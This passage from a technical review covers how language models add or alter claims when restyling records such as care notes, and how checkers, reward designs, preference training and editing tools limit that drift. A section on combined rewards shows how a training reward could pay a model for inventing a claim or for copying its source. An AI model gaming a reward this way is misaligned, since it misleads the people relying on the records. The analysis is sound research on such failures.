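Similarity scores were useful mainly for finding omissions. BERTScore's correlation with error severity was −0.75 for deletions, −0.40 for insertions and −0.13 for substitutions, where −1 would be perfect. Devaraj and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect each kind of error. For the most severe substitutions, the classifier scored 9.5 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. It had only 33 such training examples, and much stronger models now exist, so the score is mainly of historical interest.

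Later schemes also classify insertions by whether they are true. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) has a category for additions that are on topic but false according to general knowledge. This distinction makes sense for medical research, where a correct explanation of a term helps the reader. It would not help with Mr A, because general knowledge can't show whether his daughter is devoted. Researchers are still working on detection. A contest described in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) required systems to find unfaithful sentences in simplified scientific text and identify the type of error, such as "ungrounded injection".

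### How accurate current checkers are

The usual test for claim checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. People have labeled each claim as supported or unsupported by a given document. The benchmark's main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested a system that breaks up claims and combines the answers of up to three models. The system scored 79.5 percent, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard. The researchers founded the company that sells the system, but they released its answer to every claim, so others can check the score.

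| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| Model A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| Model B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% |

The third model, a general-purpose one, accepted 79.7 percent of supported claims and caught 79.5 percent of unsupported ones when tested alone on a sample of about 3,000.

False alarms would be a burden because most claims in a rewrite are sound. Suppose a care team checks 500 claims from rewritten notes, of which 20 are unsupported. Given its detection and false-alarm rates, the combined system would catch 15 of the 20 but also flag 87 sound claims. Model A would catch 13 and flag 52 sound ones. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms teach people to ignore a checker.

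These rates may not carry over to restyled notes, since the benchmark consists mostly of summaries and answers to questions. A restyled note follows its source closely, which should make each claim easier to find. But changing the register involves a lot of rewording, which causes false alarms. In a dataset of heavily paraphrased one-sentence news summaries, the combined system accepted only 65 percent of the supported claims.

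The evidence on splitting claims is mixed. On longer news summaries, the combined system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, and Model A caught 21. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 15 summaries that their system judged correctly and Model A did not, and in eight of them the difference came from checking one sentence at a time. In *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 split the claims before ten checkers assessed them, and no checker's average score changed by more than half a point. Splitting probably matters little when a claim is already short and more when a long, mostly accurate text contains one wrong detail. A rewritten care note is closer to the second case.

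FaithLens is a small model (8 billion parameters) that gives a verdict and explains it. Training rewarded it when its explanation helped a weaker model reach the right answer. It scored 86.4 on a measure similar to balanced accuracy, against 86.1 for GPT-5.2, at less than a hundredth of the cost. These scores aren't comparable with those of Hobbs and Hinson, because Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the benchmark. Earlier researchers had found that 9.1 percent of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6 percent had the wrong label. For someone reviewing a note, the explanation may be more useful than a small gain in accuracy, since it can point to the word that lacks support.

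### Scores that change when the meaning doesn't

A checker for restyled text should give the same score to two versions that differ only in wording. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six automatic measures for this, using human-written summaries of stories, court judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its facts, such as paraphrasing, simplifying or swapping in synonyms.

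Paraphrasing changed scores most on legal text. When GPT-4o paraphrased the summaries of court judgments, the average score from one measure, AlignScore, fell from 0.52 to 0.38 out of 1. With a pass mark of 0.45, the average summary would have gone from passing to failing. The average from MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims, rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. On the stories and scientific papers, no measure's average changed by more than 0.04, although larger changes in individual texts could have cancelled out.

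The largest drops came from edits that were supposed to add a negative without changing the meaning, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". MiniCheck's score for the legal summaries fell to 0.40. Many of these edits seem to have changed the meaning, though Mujahid and colleagues treat the drops as a weakness of the measures. An entailment model found contradictions in 54 to 68 percent of the negated sentences, compared with about 5 percent or less for every other kind of edit. One edit printed in the paper changed a statement that certain programs learn from observations into a statement that they do not. A good checker should lower its score for that, so these results provide little evidence about false alarms.

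Inserting an unrelated sentence from the source document often raised the score. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that adding a random true sentence to a summary with a known error also raised the score on most of the measures they tested, in many cases by as much as correcting the error did. Averaging can cause this. If 19 of the 20 claims in a note have support, its precision is 95 percent, and adding five sentences copied from the source raises it to 96 percent, even though the invented claim is still there. A check on records should therefore list every unsupported claim instead of reporting an average.

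Ramprasad and Wallace found that a prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini, was the least affected by harmless edits, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When a source contradicted well-known facts, it scored an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent for ordinary sources. A care note can also contain a surprising fact, such as an unusual dose, and a judge might accept a rewrite that "corrects" it.

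### Quotations and other jobs for simple rules

A quotation is the easiest kind of addition to catch, because quotation marks indicate the speaker's exact words. A program can search the source for each quotation in the rewrite, ignoring differences in spacing and apostrophe style, without needing a model to interpret the words. For example, it flags "I don't like to be a bother" because those words appear nowhere in the note about Mr A.

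Some systems accept near matches, which is too loose for this purpose. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a tool for assessing whether research is new, checks quotations with this formula:

Similarity = 2M / T

Similarity is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words or symbols and T is the total number in both texts. Suppose the source quotes Mr A as saying "I do not want to go home" and the rewrite has "I do want to go home". Six words match and the two texts have 13 words between them, so the similarity is 12/13, or 0.92. The code printed in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels any score of 0.8 or higher "exact". It also compares the quotation with a whole passage, so a perfect seven-word quotation from a 93-word passage would score only 0.14.

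The check should also search the rewrite for each quotation in the source. *CHASE* (2026), a study of what happens to online content when writers care only about search ranking, audited texts that a model had rewritten. It found unsupported factual content in 3.4 percent of them and missing quotations in 2.1 percent.

Exact matching can't detect when a rewrite credits real words to the wrong person, and it can't check "He says he doesn't like to be a bother", which has no quotation marks. A claim check has to cover both cases. Numbers are also hard to compare, since "1/1,000" and "one in a thousand" share no digits. In the system built by Hobbs and Hinson, a rule that compared numbers rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones.

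Rules can also look for lost qualifications. *FACTWASH* (2026) compares conversations with the notes that an AI system stores about them, and checks whether a note has dropped a hedge, a condition, a date, a denial or the name of whoever made the claim. The paper predicts that checks for denials and conditions will work on new kinds of text, because they depend on a small set of words such as "not" and "if". Checks for hedges and attributions should work less well there, because people can express these in many more ways. When nothing in the source matches a stored sentence, the program reports it as uncheckable instead of passing it, which is a sensible way to handle an invented remark.

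### The same altered sentence in different surroundings

Kaliutau's study tests the case that matters most for restyling, where one claim has changed along with all the wording around it. Kaliutau changed one claim in each of 80 passages. Forty changes affected possibility ("may" to "will"), 29 affected frequency or quantity ("some streams" to "all streams") and 11 affected precision ("roughly" to "exactly").

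Four models then judged whether each altered passage preserved the meaning of its source, under three conditions. In the bare condition, the planted change was the only difference. In the rewrite condition, Gemma 4 31B had reworded all the sentences except the altered one, which it copied word for word. In the checklist condition, the judges saw the same reworded passages but also received Kaliutau's checklist of points such as negation and frequency, and were told to reject any passage that added a claim, dropped one, or changed how certain one was.

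The table shows how many altered passages each judge wrongly approved. The totals fall short of 80 where a judge gave no usable answer.

| Judge | Bare change | Reworded passage | Reworded passage with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

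Kaliutau measured the effect of rewording using only the passages for which a judge had answered both before and after the rewording. DeepSeek approved 42 of its 70 passages only after the rewording and none only before it, so its approval rate rose by 60.0 percentage points. The rate rose by 35.1 points for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. The checklist then cut false approvals by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. All of these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the missing answers could not have reversed their direction.

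Some judges seem to have detected the change but treated it as unimportant. In 13 of Qwen's 27 false approvals of reworded passages, its explanation contained both the original qualifier and the new one. DeepSeek called one change from "often" to "always" minor without the checklist, but rejected the same passage with it, citing the change in frequency. The basic instruction was only to check whether a passage preserved the source's meaning, which a judge could interpret as its general message. The checklist probably worked partly by setting a stricter standard. Gemma's explanations never contained both qualifiers, and it had the most false approvals of any judge when using the checklist.

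The study has several limits. One annotator chose the 80 changes, and one model did all the rewording. That model also made other possible changes of meaning in 20 of the 24 passages reviewed. These gave a judge more reason to reject a passage, which makes the rise in false approvals more striking. But a judge with the checklist may also have rejected some passages for these other changes without noticing the planted one. In one passage, the next sentence gave an exception to the new "always", so it was unclear whether the claim had become stronger. None of the planted changes was an added judgment like "devoted" or an invented quotation.

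The most important gap is that nobody knows how often the checklist would reject a faithful paraphrase, because the only acceptable passages in the test were copies of the source with a new heading. A judge that rejected every reworded text would have scored perfectly in the checklist condition. GLM accepted 69 of 77 copies with the checklist and 74 of 78 without it, which is a small sign that the checklist made it too strict. Kaliutau proposes adding valid full paraphrases to future tests. Until someone does that, a care team that adopts the checklist can expect fewer false approvals but can't estimate how many good rewrites the checklist will reject.

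## Can models be trained to change register and leave assertions alone?

Training can reduce the unsupported statements a model adds when it changes a text's register, but the available studies don't show that training protects every claim. The most encouraging result is from medicine, where Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) used training to roughly halve the unsupported and false statements in a small model's instructions for hospital patients (*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*). Training the same model on clinicians' own instructions nearly doubled these errors. Results therefore depend heavily on the examples and rewards developers choose.

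### Separate codes for style and content

Early researchers tried to build systems that could change a sentence's style and keep its content by storing the two separately. They seldom had examples of the same content in two styles, so most had to work with a separate collection of texts for each style. Troiano and colleagues explain that writers rarely produce paired examples and that commissioning them is expensive.

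Many of these systems were autoencoders. An encoder E turns a sentence x into a code, which is a list of numbers, and a generator G tries to turn the code back into the sentence. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss:

L_rec = average of −log p_G(x | E(x))

The loss is low when the generator gives the original sentence a high probability, so the code has to hold everything needed to rebuild it. To take the style out of the code, Fu and colleagues added a classifier C that tries to recognize the style from the code, while the encoder learns to make it fail. The combined objective has this form:

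min over E and G, max over C: L_rec − λ L_C

L_C is the classifier's error, and λ sets how much that error counts. If training succeeds, the code holds only content, and the system can supply the new style separately.

Training an encoder to hide a text's style from a classifier works poorly when texts in the two styles are about different things. Troiano and colleagues give the example of texts for children and scholarly papers, which have little content in common. Suppose that 60 percent of person-centred care notes mention a daughter and only 10 percent of clinical notes do. The classifier can then use "daughter" as a clue to the style, and the encoder can prevent this only by removing the mention from its code. But the generator needs that information to rebuild the sentence. After training, the code therefore keeps some style and loses some content, and the generator fills the gaps with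 whatever is typical of the target style.

Another approach was to translate a sentence into a foreign language, which removes some traces of style, and impose the new style when translating it back. Other systems rewrote a sentence in the new style, rewrote the result in the old style and compared it with the original. This comparison penalizes lost content but can miss additions. A system could insert "devoted" in the first rewrite and delete it in the second, and the final text would still match the original note about Mr A.

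*Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Narasimhan, Dey and Desarkar, 2022) describes a later autoencoder, meant to give sentences with similar styles similar codes so that simple arithmetic on the codes could change the style. In a test on 1,950 artificial sentences, the sentence with the closest code to "the man said the pasta is spicy" was "the man said the staff is spicy". Both count as complaints in that test, but about different things, so a small error in the code could change a fact.

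The researchers also counted as style any attribute that a dataset labeled, including whether two sentences agree or contradict each other. A system that does well at changing that attribute changes the content by design.

### Rewards for good rewrites

Large language models can already write in many registers, so researchers turned to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn higher rewards. For *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2024) first trained Google's PaLM 2 on 24,384 examples, each with an instruction, a source text and a rewrite. About three-quarters came from Wikipedia's revision history, where an editor's note such as "make the text easier to read" can serve as the instruction. Language models wrote the instructions and rewrites for the rest.

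The researchers used an entailment model to check for unsupported content in both directions. They deleted such content where simple rules could fix the problem and discarded the other faulty examples. Even so, the machine-written rewrites averaged 267 words, compared with 139 for their sources. Some instructions may have asked for more detail, but a model trained on rewrites nearly twice as long as their sources also learns to add material.

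For the reward, the researchers sampled several rewrites of each text and scored them 1 or 0. To score 1, a rewrite had to pass all of these tests:

- The entailment score had to be at least 0.7 in both directions.
- The edit ratio, meaning the number of word edits divided by the length of the source, had to reach a minimum, so a copy would fail.
- If the instruction asked for a shorter text, the rewrite could be at most 0.6 times as long as the source. If it asked for elaboration, the rewrite had to be at least twice as long.

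A reward model then learned from pairs of one passing and one failing rewrite of the same text. Its loss was:

loss = −log σ(r(x, t_good) − r(x, t_bad))

Here r is the reward, and σ converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability. The loss falls as the reward model scores the passing rewrite further above the failing one.

The table compares versions of the model on the researchers' own benchmark. "Support" is the entailment score from source to rewrite, and "coverage" is the score from rewrite to source. Language experts rated content preservation from 0 to 2 on a sample of 80 texts.

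| Rewrites by | Edit ratio | Support | Coverage | Experts' content rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 trained on examples only | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.78 |
| With a general reward model | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.81 | not rated |
| With the reward model trained on pass/fail pairs | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.84 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.78 |
| People | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.95 |

Training on the pass/fail pairs mainly helped the model keep more of the source. Entailment was part of the reward, so the entailment scores were likely to rise, but the experts' ratings also rose slightly. GPT-3.5 matched the entailment scores without this training, although it changed far fewer words. People preserved the source best, even though they reworded it the most.

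Any minimum edit ratio would penalize a rewrite that made a note warmer by changing only two words. The paper gives its minimum as 1.2, which may be a misprint, since the finished model's ratio averaged only 0.29.

The experts' scale was also too lenient for official records. A rewrite could add an unsupported statement and still get the top score for factuality, if the statement was unimportant or the rater couldn't tell whether it was true. No rater could tell whether Mr A had said "I don't like to be a bother", so the rewrite that invented this quotation might have received the top score.

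In *DR GENRÉ*, Li, Nham and colleagues (2025) trained one model to correct facts, change style and revise emails, using about 134,000 examples. They replaced the single score with separate feedback on three goals. "Agreement" means following the instruction, "coherence" means the new text doesn't contradict itself, and "conciseness" means avoiding unnecessary edits. For example, if the user asks the model to fill in someone's birth date, a coherent rewrite must also correct an earlier sentence that says the person's age is unknown, and a concise one adds no other details, even true ones.

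A larger model scored ten rewrites of each text for agreement and coherence. The researchers used the best and worst of the ten to train a reward model for each goal, and measured conciseness with an edit-distance formula. The total reward was:

R = w₁ × agreement + w₂ × coherence + w₃ × conciseness

For style tasks, the weights were 3/9, 4/9 and 2/9. To test whether it helps to set weights by task, the researchers also trained a version with the same weights for every task (9/16, 2/16 and 5/16). They compared both with a model trained on a pass-or-fail reward like the one in *RewriteLM*. These are the results on the *RewriteLM* benchmark:

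| Training | Average words | Support | Coverage | Agreement | Edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 102 | 0.891 | 0.872 | 0.916 | 0.108 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 181 | 0.926 | 0.883 | 0.904 | 0.250 |
| Separate rewards, same weights for all tasks | 107 | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.943 | 0.120 |
| Separate rewards, weights set by task | 101 | 0.894 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.154 |

Setting the weights by task made the model better at following instructions but barely changed support and coverage compared with training on examples alone. This is unsurprising, because none of the three goals directly measures whether the source supports the rewrite. The coherence score depends only on the new text, so an invented claim can pass if it is consistent with the rest of that text. The pass-or-fail reward, which did include entailment, produced the best scores for support and coverage. But the model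 trained with it produced rewrites about 80 percent longer than those of the model with task-specific weights, and a single entailment score for a long text can fail to reflect one false claim.

An example in the paper shows how a judge can reward additions. A user asks for a more enthusiastic email to a project team and supplies achievements to mention. The model trained with separate rewards includes them, but also calls the project "a huge win for our team and our company" and adds "We are truly unstoppable." The model judge gave this version 0.9 and the plainer one 0.7, and praised another addition, "Celebrate with me!" Such additions do little harm in a team email, but a reward model trained on these judgments would also encourage them in a care note.

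### What a combined score pays for

A reward for restyling records should measure the claims themselves. A simple version, with invented weights, could be:

R = 0.4S + 0.3P + 0.2C + 0.1L

S is the strength of the requested style, and P and C are the precision and recall from a claim-by-claim check, so P falls when the rewrite adds a claim and C falls when it loses one. L is 1 if the length stays within 30 percent of the source's and falls outside that range. All four run from 0 to 1. The alternative is a hard requirement, which sets the whole reward to zero if P or C is below 1. Here is how both would score three rewrites of a care note with 20 claims:

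| Rewrite | S | P | C | L | Weighted sum | Hard requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the source | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Faithful and fairly warm | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Very warm, with one invented claim | 0.90 | 20/21 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, the rewrite with the invented claim scores higher. The invention lowers the total by 0.3/21, or about 0.014, and a rise of only 0.036 in the style score offsets that. The penalty for each false claim also shrinks as texts get longer, whereas in a note with two claims, one invention would lower the total by 0.1. Under the hard requirement, added warmth cannot offset a false claim.

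Researchers have trained models for related tasks both with and without a separate reward for content. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a reward that weights style at 0.6, content at 0.3 and completeness at 0.1. *StoryLens* (2026), which rewrites stories to suit a reader's preferences, has no separate content term. Its reward adds a preference score to 0.15 times a length term, which discourages rewrites shorter than 0.7 times or longer than 1.3 times the length of the original.

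*Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech, sets the reward to zero if a speech recognizer's transcript of the generated audio differs from the script by too many characters. According to the paper, rewarding style too strongly often damages the content, while rewarding only content produces flat speech. The zero-reward rule is easier to apply to speech than to rewriting, because a script gives the exact words, whereas a restyled note has many correct wordings.

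Either kind of reward can also favor copying. Under the weighted sum, a copy earns 0.64 with almost no change in style. Early in training, a model might produce a rewrite that scores 0.5 for style but gets a third of what it says wrong and loses a third of the source's claims. That rewrite would earn 0.63, slightly less than the copy.

The hard requirement makes copying even more attractive because a copy never fails it. Suppose the model has a 2 percent chance of altering each of the 20 claims. About 67 percent of its fairly warm rewrites would pass, so their average reward would be 0.67 × 0.84, or 0.56, compared with 0.64 for copying.

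Errors by the claim checker would make this worse. One checker Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted 89.1 percent of supported claims. If its errors were independent, it would accept every claim in only about one in ten flawless rewrites with 20 claims. Copies would probably pass much more often because they are easier to check. The checker also accepted a third of the unsupported claims, so training would reinforce the kinds of invention it tends to accept.

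A hard requirement can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. The story and speech papers all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model produces several outputs for the same request and training favors those with higher rewards. If every rewrite scores zero, training has none to favor.

A developer could discourage copying by also requiring a minimum style score, and waive that requirement when the source already has the requested register. This would be fairer than requiring a minimum number of edits, since changing a few words can be enough to change the tone of a short note. None of these studies tested this combination of rewards, so the calculations show only what each rule would encourage.

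### Pairs that differ in one claim

Preference training doesn't need an exact score for each rewrite, only a judgment about which of two is better. To teach a model to change the register and leave the assertions alone, a developer could combine two kinds of pairs. In one, the texts make the same assertions in different registers. In the other, they share a register but differ in one assertion. A single training example can contain both:

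| Role | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | Mr A sometimes skips lunch. His daughter visits on Sundays. |
| Preferred rewrite | Mr A sometimes goes without his lunch. His daughter comes to see him on Sundays. |
| Rejected rewrite | Mr A often goes without his lunch. His daughter comes to see him on Sundays. |

The source and the preferred rewrite show the model what to change. The two rewrites are equally warm, so warmth can't be the reason for preferring one.

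A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), would use the example like this:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the source with the request, y⁺ is the preferred rewrite and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability the model now assigns to a rewrite, π₀ is the probability it assigned before training, and β controls how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the loss. When training starts, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred rewrite and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626.

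The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Both rewrites begin with "Mr A", so that part cancels out, and their later words are also the same. Training therefore mostly affects the choice between "sometimes" and "often". If the rejected rewrite were also colder or shorter, the model could reduce the loss by learning to write warmer or longer texts, without learning anything about frequency.

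A useful dataset would also need rejected rewrites that add "devoted" or an invented quotation, that leave out Sunday, and that copy a source whose register needed to change. The rejected rewrites would need to include both weakened and strengthened claims, because a model trained to avoid only strengthened claims might learn to weaken everything.

Training on pairs of texts that differ only in register may not be enough to teach a model to leave assertions alone, since models made more factual errors after Ibrahim and colleagues trained them on warmer replies. Pairs written by people can also contain different claims, as Devaraj and colleagues found in professionally simplified news. Someone would have to check that both texts in each pair make the same claims before using it for training.

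*Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) uses training data in a similar format. For each editing policy, it collects triplets of a source text, a preferred simplification and a dispreferred one, with both simplifications taken from the outputs of four language models. Complete outputs from different models can differ in many ways, so the model being trained may not learn which difference mattered. The training method also avoids penalizing a rejected text too heavily if it is only slightly worse than the preferred one. That makes sense for awkward phrasing, but a developer of a tool for records would have to make sure that a text with a one-word change to a claim didn't count as only slightly worse.

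Belem and colleagues suggest training models to preserve certainty, either on example rewrites that do so or with preferences and rewards that penalize shifts. They did not run this training, and their reported improvements came from prompts. If a developer used their model judge to choose the preference pairs, its mistakes would enter the training data. Limiting the data to clear shifts in certainty would reduce these mistakes, but the trained model might then learn little about subtler shifts.

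### A test on hospital notes

Of these studies, the one by Seethakantha and colleagues comes closest to testing the idea. Their models turned a hospital's account of a patient's stay into instructions for the patient to take home. This task involves condensing the text as well as changing its register, so it is harder to judge than a change of tone alone.

To create preference pairs without human labels, the researchers had a model write the instructions and used a detector to flag content that the source didn't support. The model revised the flagged parts, and the process repeated until it reached a fixed limit or the detector found nothing more. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revised version over the first. The two versions usually have a similar register, so they should differ mainly in what they assert.

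Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each text counted the errors and rated the writing from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. An "unsupported" statement doesn't appear in the source, and a "contradicted" statement conflicts with it.

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total | Consistency with source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
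| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 | 4.08 | 4.05 |
| Training on clinicians' instructions | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 | 4.53 |
| Revision guided by a detector, no training | 17 | 5 | 22 | 4.13 | 4.53 |
| Preference training on the revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 | 4.40 | 4.05 |

Preference training cut unsupported statements by two-thirds but left the number of contradicted ones unchanged. The counts are small, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Still, it suggests that the training did more to prevent additions than alterations that contradict the source, such as a changed dose.

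Training on clinicians' instructions made the text more fluent and much less faithful. A likely reason is that clinicians know things about a patient that aren't in the account of the hospital stay. Their instructions are accurate, but a model given only the account learns to state things its source doesn't contain. The same could happen if a care provider trained a model on its best person-centred notes, because the people who wrote them had met the person they were describing.

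Preference training helped some models more than others. It halved Llama 3.2 3B's errors, from 26 to 13, but lowered Gemma 3 4B's only from 15 to 13. A single clinician counted the errors for these two models. When the models were given only a prompt, GPT-5 made 36 errors, more than any of the three smaller models.

The trained model also depends on what the detector can find. The best results came from pairs made with MedCat, a program that links words to medical vocabularies. It can flag a procedure or drug that is missing from the source, but it would probably miss "devoted" and the change from "sometimes" to "often", since neither involves a medical concept. Seethakantha and colleagues say that texts outside medicine and other kinds of medical notes have yet to be explored. A developer working on police or court records would need a detector for claims about who said or did what.

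### What grammar correction shows about restraint

Grammar correction poses a simpler version of the same problem. In minimal-edit correction, a model should fix mistakes and leave everything else alone, but language models also tend to polish sentences that are already correct.

While preparing data for *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B to fix only the spacing in corrected sentences by learners of English. The model made other changes in 6 to 8 percent of the examples. Most of these changes fixed real mistakes that human annotators had missed, but 10 to 13 percent of those the researchers reviewed either failed to fix a mistake or created a new one.

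The researchers then trained Gemma 2 9B, a small language model, on different mixtures of sentences with and without errors. They also turned each corrected sentence into an extra example that needed no changes. For example, the pair "Alice have a cat" and "Alice has a cat" gave a second example with "Alice has a cat" as both input and output. In grammar correction, precision is the share of the model's edits that match the annotators' corrections, and recall is the share of the annotators' corrections that the model makes.

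| Training examples | Share with errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 100% | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| Sentences with and without errors | 65–69% | 69.0% | 57.1% |
| The same, plus corrected sentences paired with themselves | about 40% | 71.4% | 53.4% |

Training on examples that need no change made the model more careful, though it missed somewhat more errors. Too much of this training stopped it from correcting. In another experiment, the researchers finished by training only on correct sentences, and varied the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. From the lowest rate to the highest, precision rose from 66 to 80 percent, while recall fell from 58 to 25 percent. At a middle setting, the model reached 79.9 percent precision and 68.9 percent recall on a separate test set, the best overall result for a single system on that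 benchmark at the time.

A developer could apply the same idea to register by training the model to return texts unchanged when they already have the requested tone. That might reduce unnecessary edits, but the rewriting experiments described above did not include it. It also wouldn't show the model how to preserve a claim in a sentence that does need rewording. Unlike grammar correction, which leaves most words in place, a change of register can affect nearly all of them.

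Li and Wan (2026), in *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, trained a reward model that compares both whole sentences and individual tokens, and gives more weight to the edited tokens. Used with GRPO, it raised scores on two benchmarks and worked significantly better than rule-based rewards. This approach might help with content drift, but the reward model would have to learn which edits change a claim, which it can't learn from grammar data.

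Training has practical limits too. Most people who use a chatbot can't retrain it, and developers have to repeat the work when they adopt a new model. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) objects to fine-tuning for grammar correction because of the computing it requires and the need to maintain a separate tuned version of each base model. It proposes having an ordinary model produce several corrections of the same text and voting on the individual edits, which requires no training.

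## What can be done when the rewrite is made?

Several methods reduce content drift without retraining the model, but none prevents every kind. The most useful ones limit how much the model can change and show a person what it changed. Researchers have tested most of them on related tasks, such as summarizing or editing code, so the results are better evidence of how well each mechanism works than of how much drift it would prevent in a care note.

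### Asking for edits instead of a new text

A model that returns a whole new text can alter any sentence in it. The software can instead ask for a list of edits, each with the original words and their replacement, and then take these steps:

1. Find the original words in the source, and discard the edit if they are missing or occur more than once.
2. Replace only those words.
3. Mark the deletion and the insertion, so that the writer can accept or refuse each edit.

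This blocks all drift outside the edited words, including the loss of whole sentences, but not drift within an edit, such as replacing "sometimes" with "often".

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, a text editor that uses GPT-4 and works much like this. In one test, 52 people had five minutes to make each travel email more professional and tailor it to a customer. Emails finished with an ordinary chatbot contained an average of 12.8 typos and informal phrases, compared with 7.0 when the editor marked suggested corrections to tone and grammar in the text. Small edits can therefore change the register a good deal.

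GPT-4 also had to flag each edit that added information. Its flags matched a manual check in 97.5 percent of 200 edits. The few disagreements were over borderline phrases such as "gastronomic adventure", so the flag may be less reliable for a word like "devoted" than for a new fact.

Other evidence on targeted edits is mixed. In *SummExecEdit* (2024), researchers asked models to plant factual errors in summaries. Claude 3 Opus produced nearly 18 percent more controlled, high-quality edits when it replaced one piece of text than when it rewrote the whole summary. But in *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), search-and-replace edits reproduced the intended text exactly in only 81 to 94 percent of cases, partly because the search text could match more than one passage. Line numbers would avoid that ambiguity, but models handle exact positions poorly, according to *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), a study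 of code editing.

The strongest counter-evidence is in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). The researchers had models make 20 successive changes to working documents, such as splitting a ledger by category and merging it again, and measured how much of the original survived. Four OpenAI models scored about 6 points lower on average when they had tools for reading files, writing files and running code. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent. However, the models mostly used the tools to write whole files, and the tasks involved much more restructuring than a change of tone. Access to editing tools therefore doesn't ensure small edits, so the software has to enforce them.

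### Placeholders for quotations, names, numbers and dates

Models can't always copy a quotation exactly, even when copying is the task. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a study of drafting education plans, checked whether the parents' quotations in each model's output appeared word for word in the interview transcript. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 95.0 percent did, but for GPT-5.4 only 46.9 percent did, or 59.4 percent ignoring punctuation. The test used just ten transcripts.

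Placeholders spare the model from copying:

1. The software replaces each quotation, name, number and date with a code, such as QUOTE1 or DAY1.
2. The model rewrites the text and leaves the codes as they are.
3. The software checks that each code appears exactly once and that the model has added no quotations, names, numbers or dates of its own.
4. It puts the original words back.

*PromptGraph* (2026) describes a system that hides private details from a chatbot by replacing them with codes. The software restores a detail only if its code matches an entry on the user's computer, so codes that the model alters or invents stay unresolved. A tool for records should go further and reject the whole rewrite, because a missing code means missing content.

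*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar method for writing reports from data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote basketball reports with references to a table of statistics, and software replaced the references with the values. More than 99 percent of the references pointed to the right entry. In a separate test, people checked reports 20 percent faster when they could see where each number came from, but they did not find more errors.

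Placeholders protect only the words they replace. A model can still change "roughly NUMBER1 percent" to "exactly NUMBER1 percent", or "NAME1 phoned NAME2" to "NAME2 phoned NAME1". Placeholders also prevent some useful changes, such as turning "1/1,000" into "one in a thousand".

A developer could protect words like "sometimes" and "may" too, or even whole sentences. In all 80 of Kaliutau's rewrites, the model copied the sentence it had been told to keep. But the text around a protected sentence can still drift. In one rewrite, the model turned a tentative inference about astronomy into a definite statement. A new sentence beside the protected one can also change how people read it.

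### One sentence at a time

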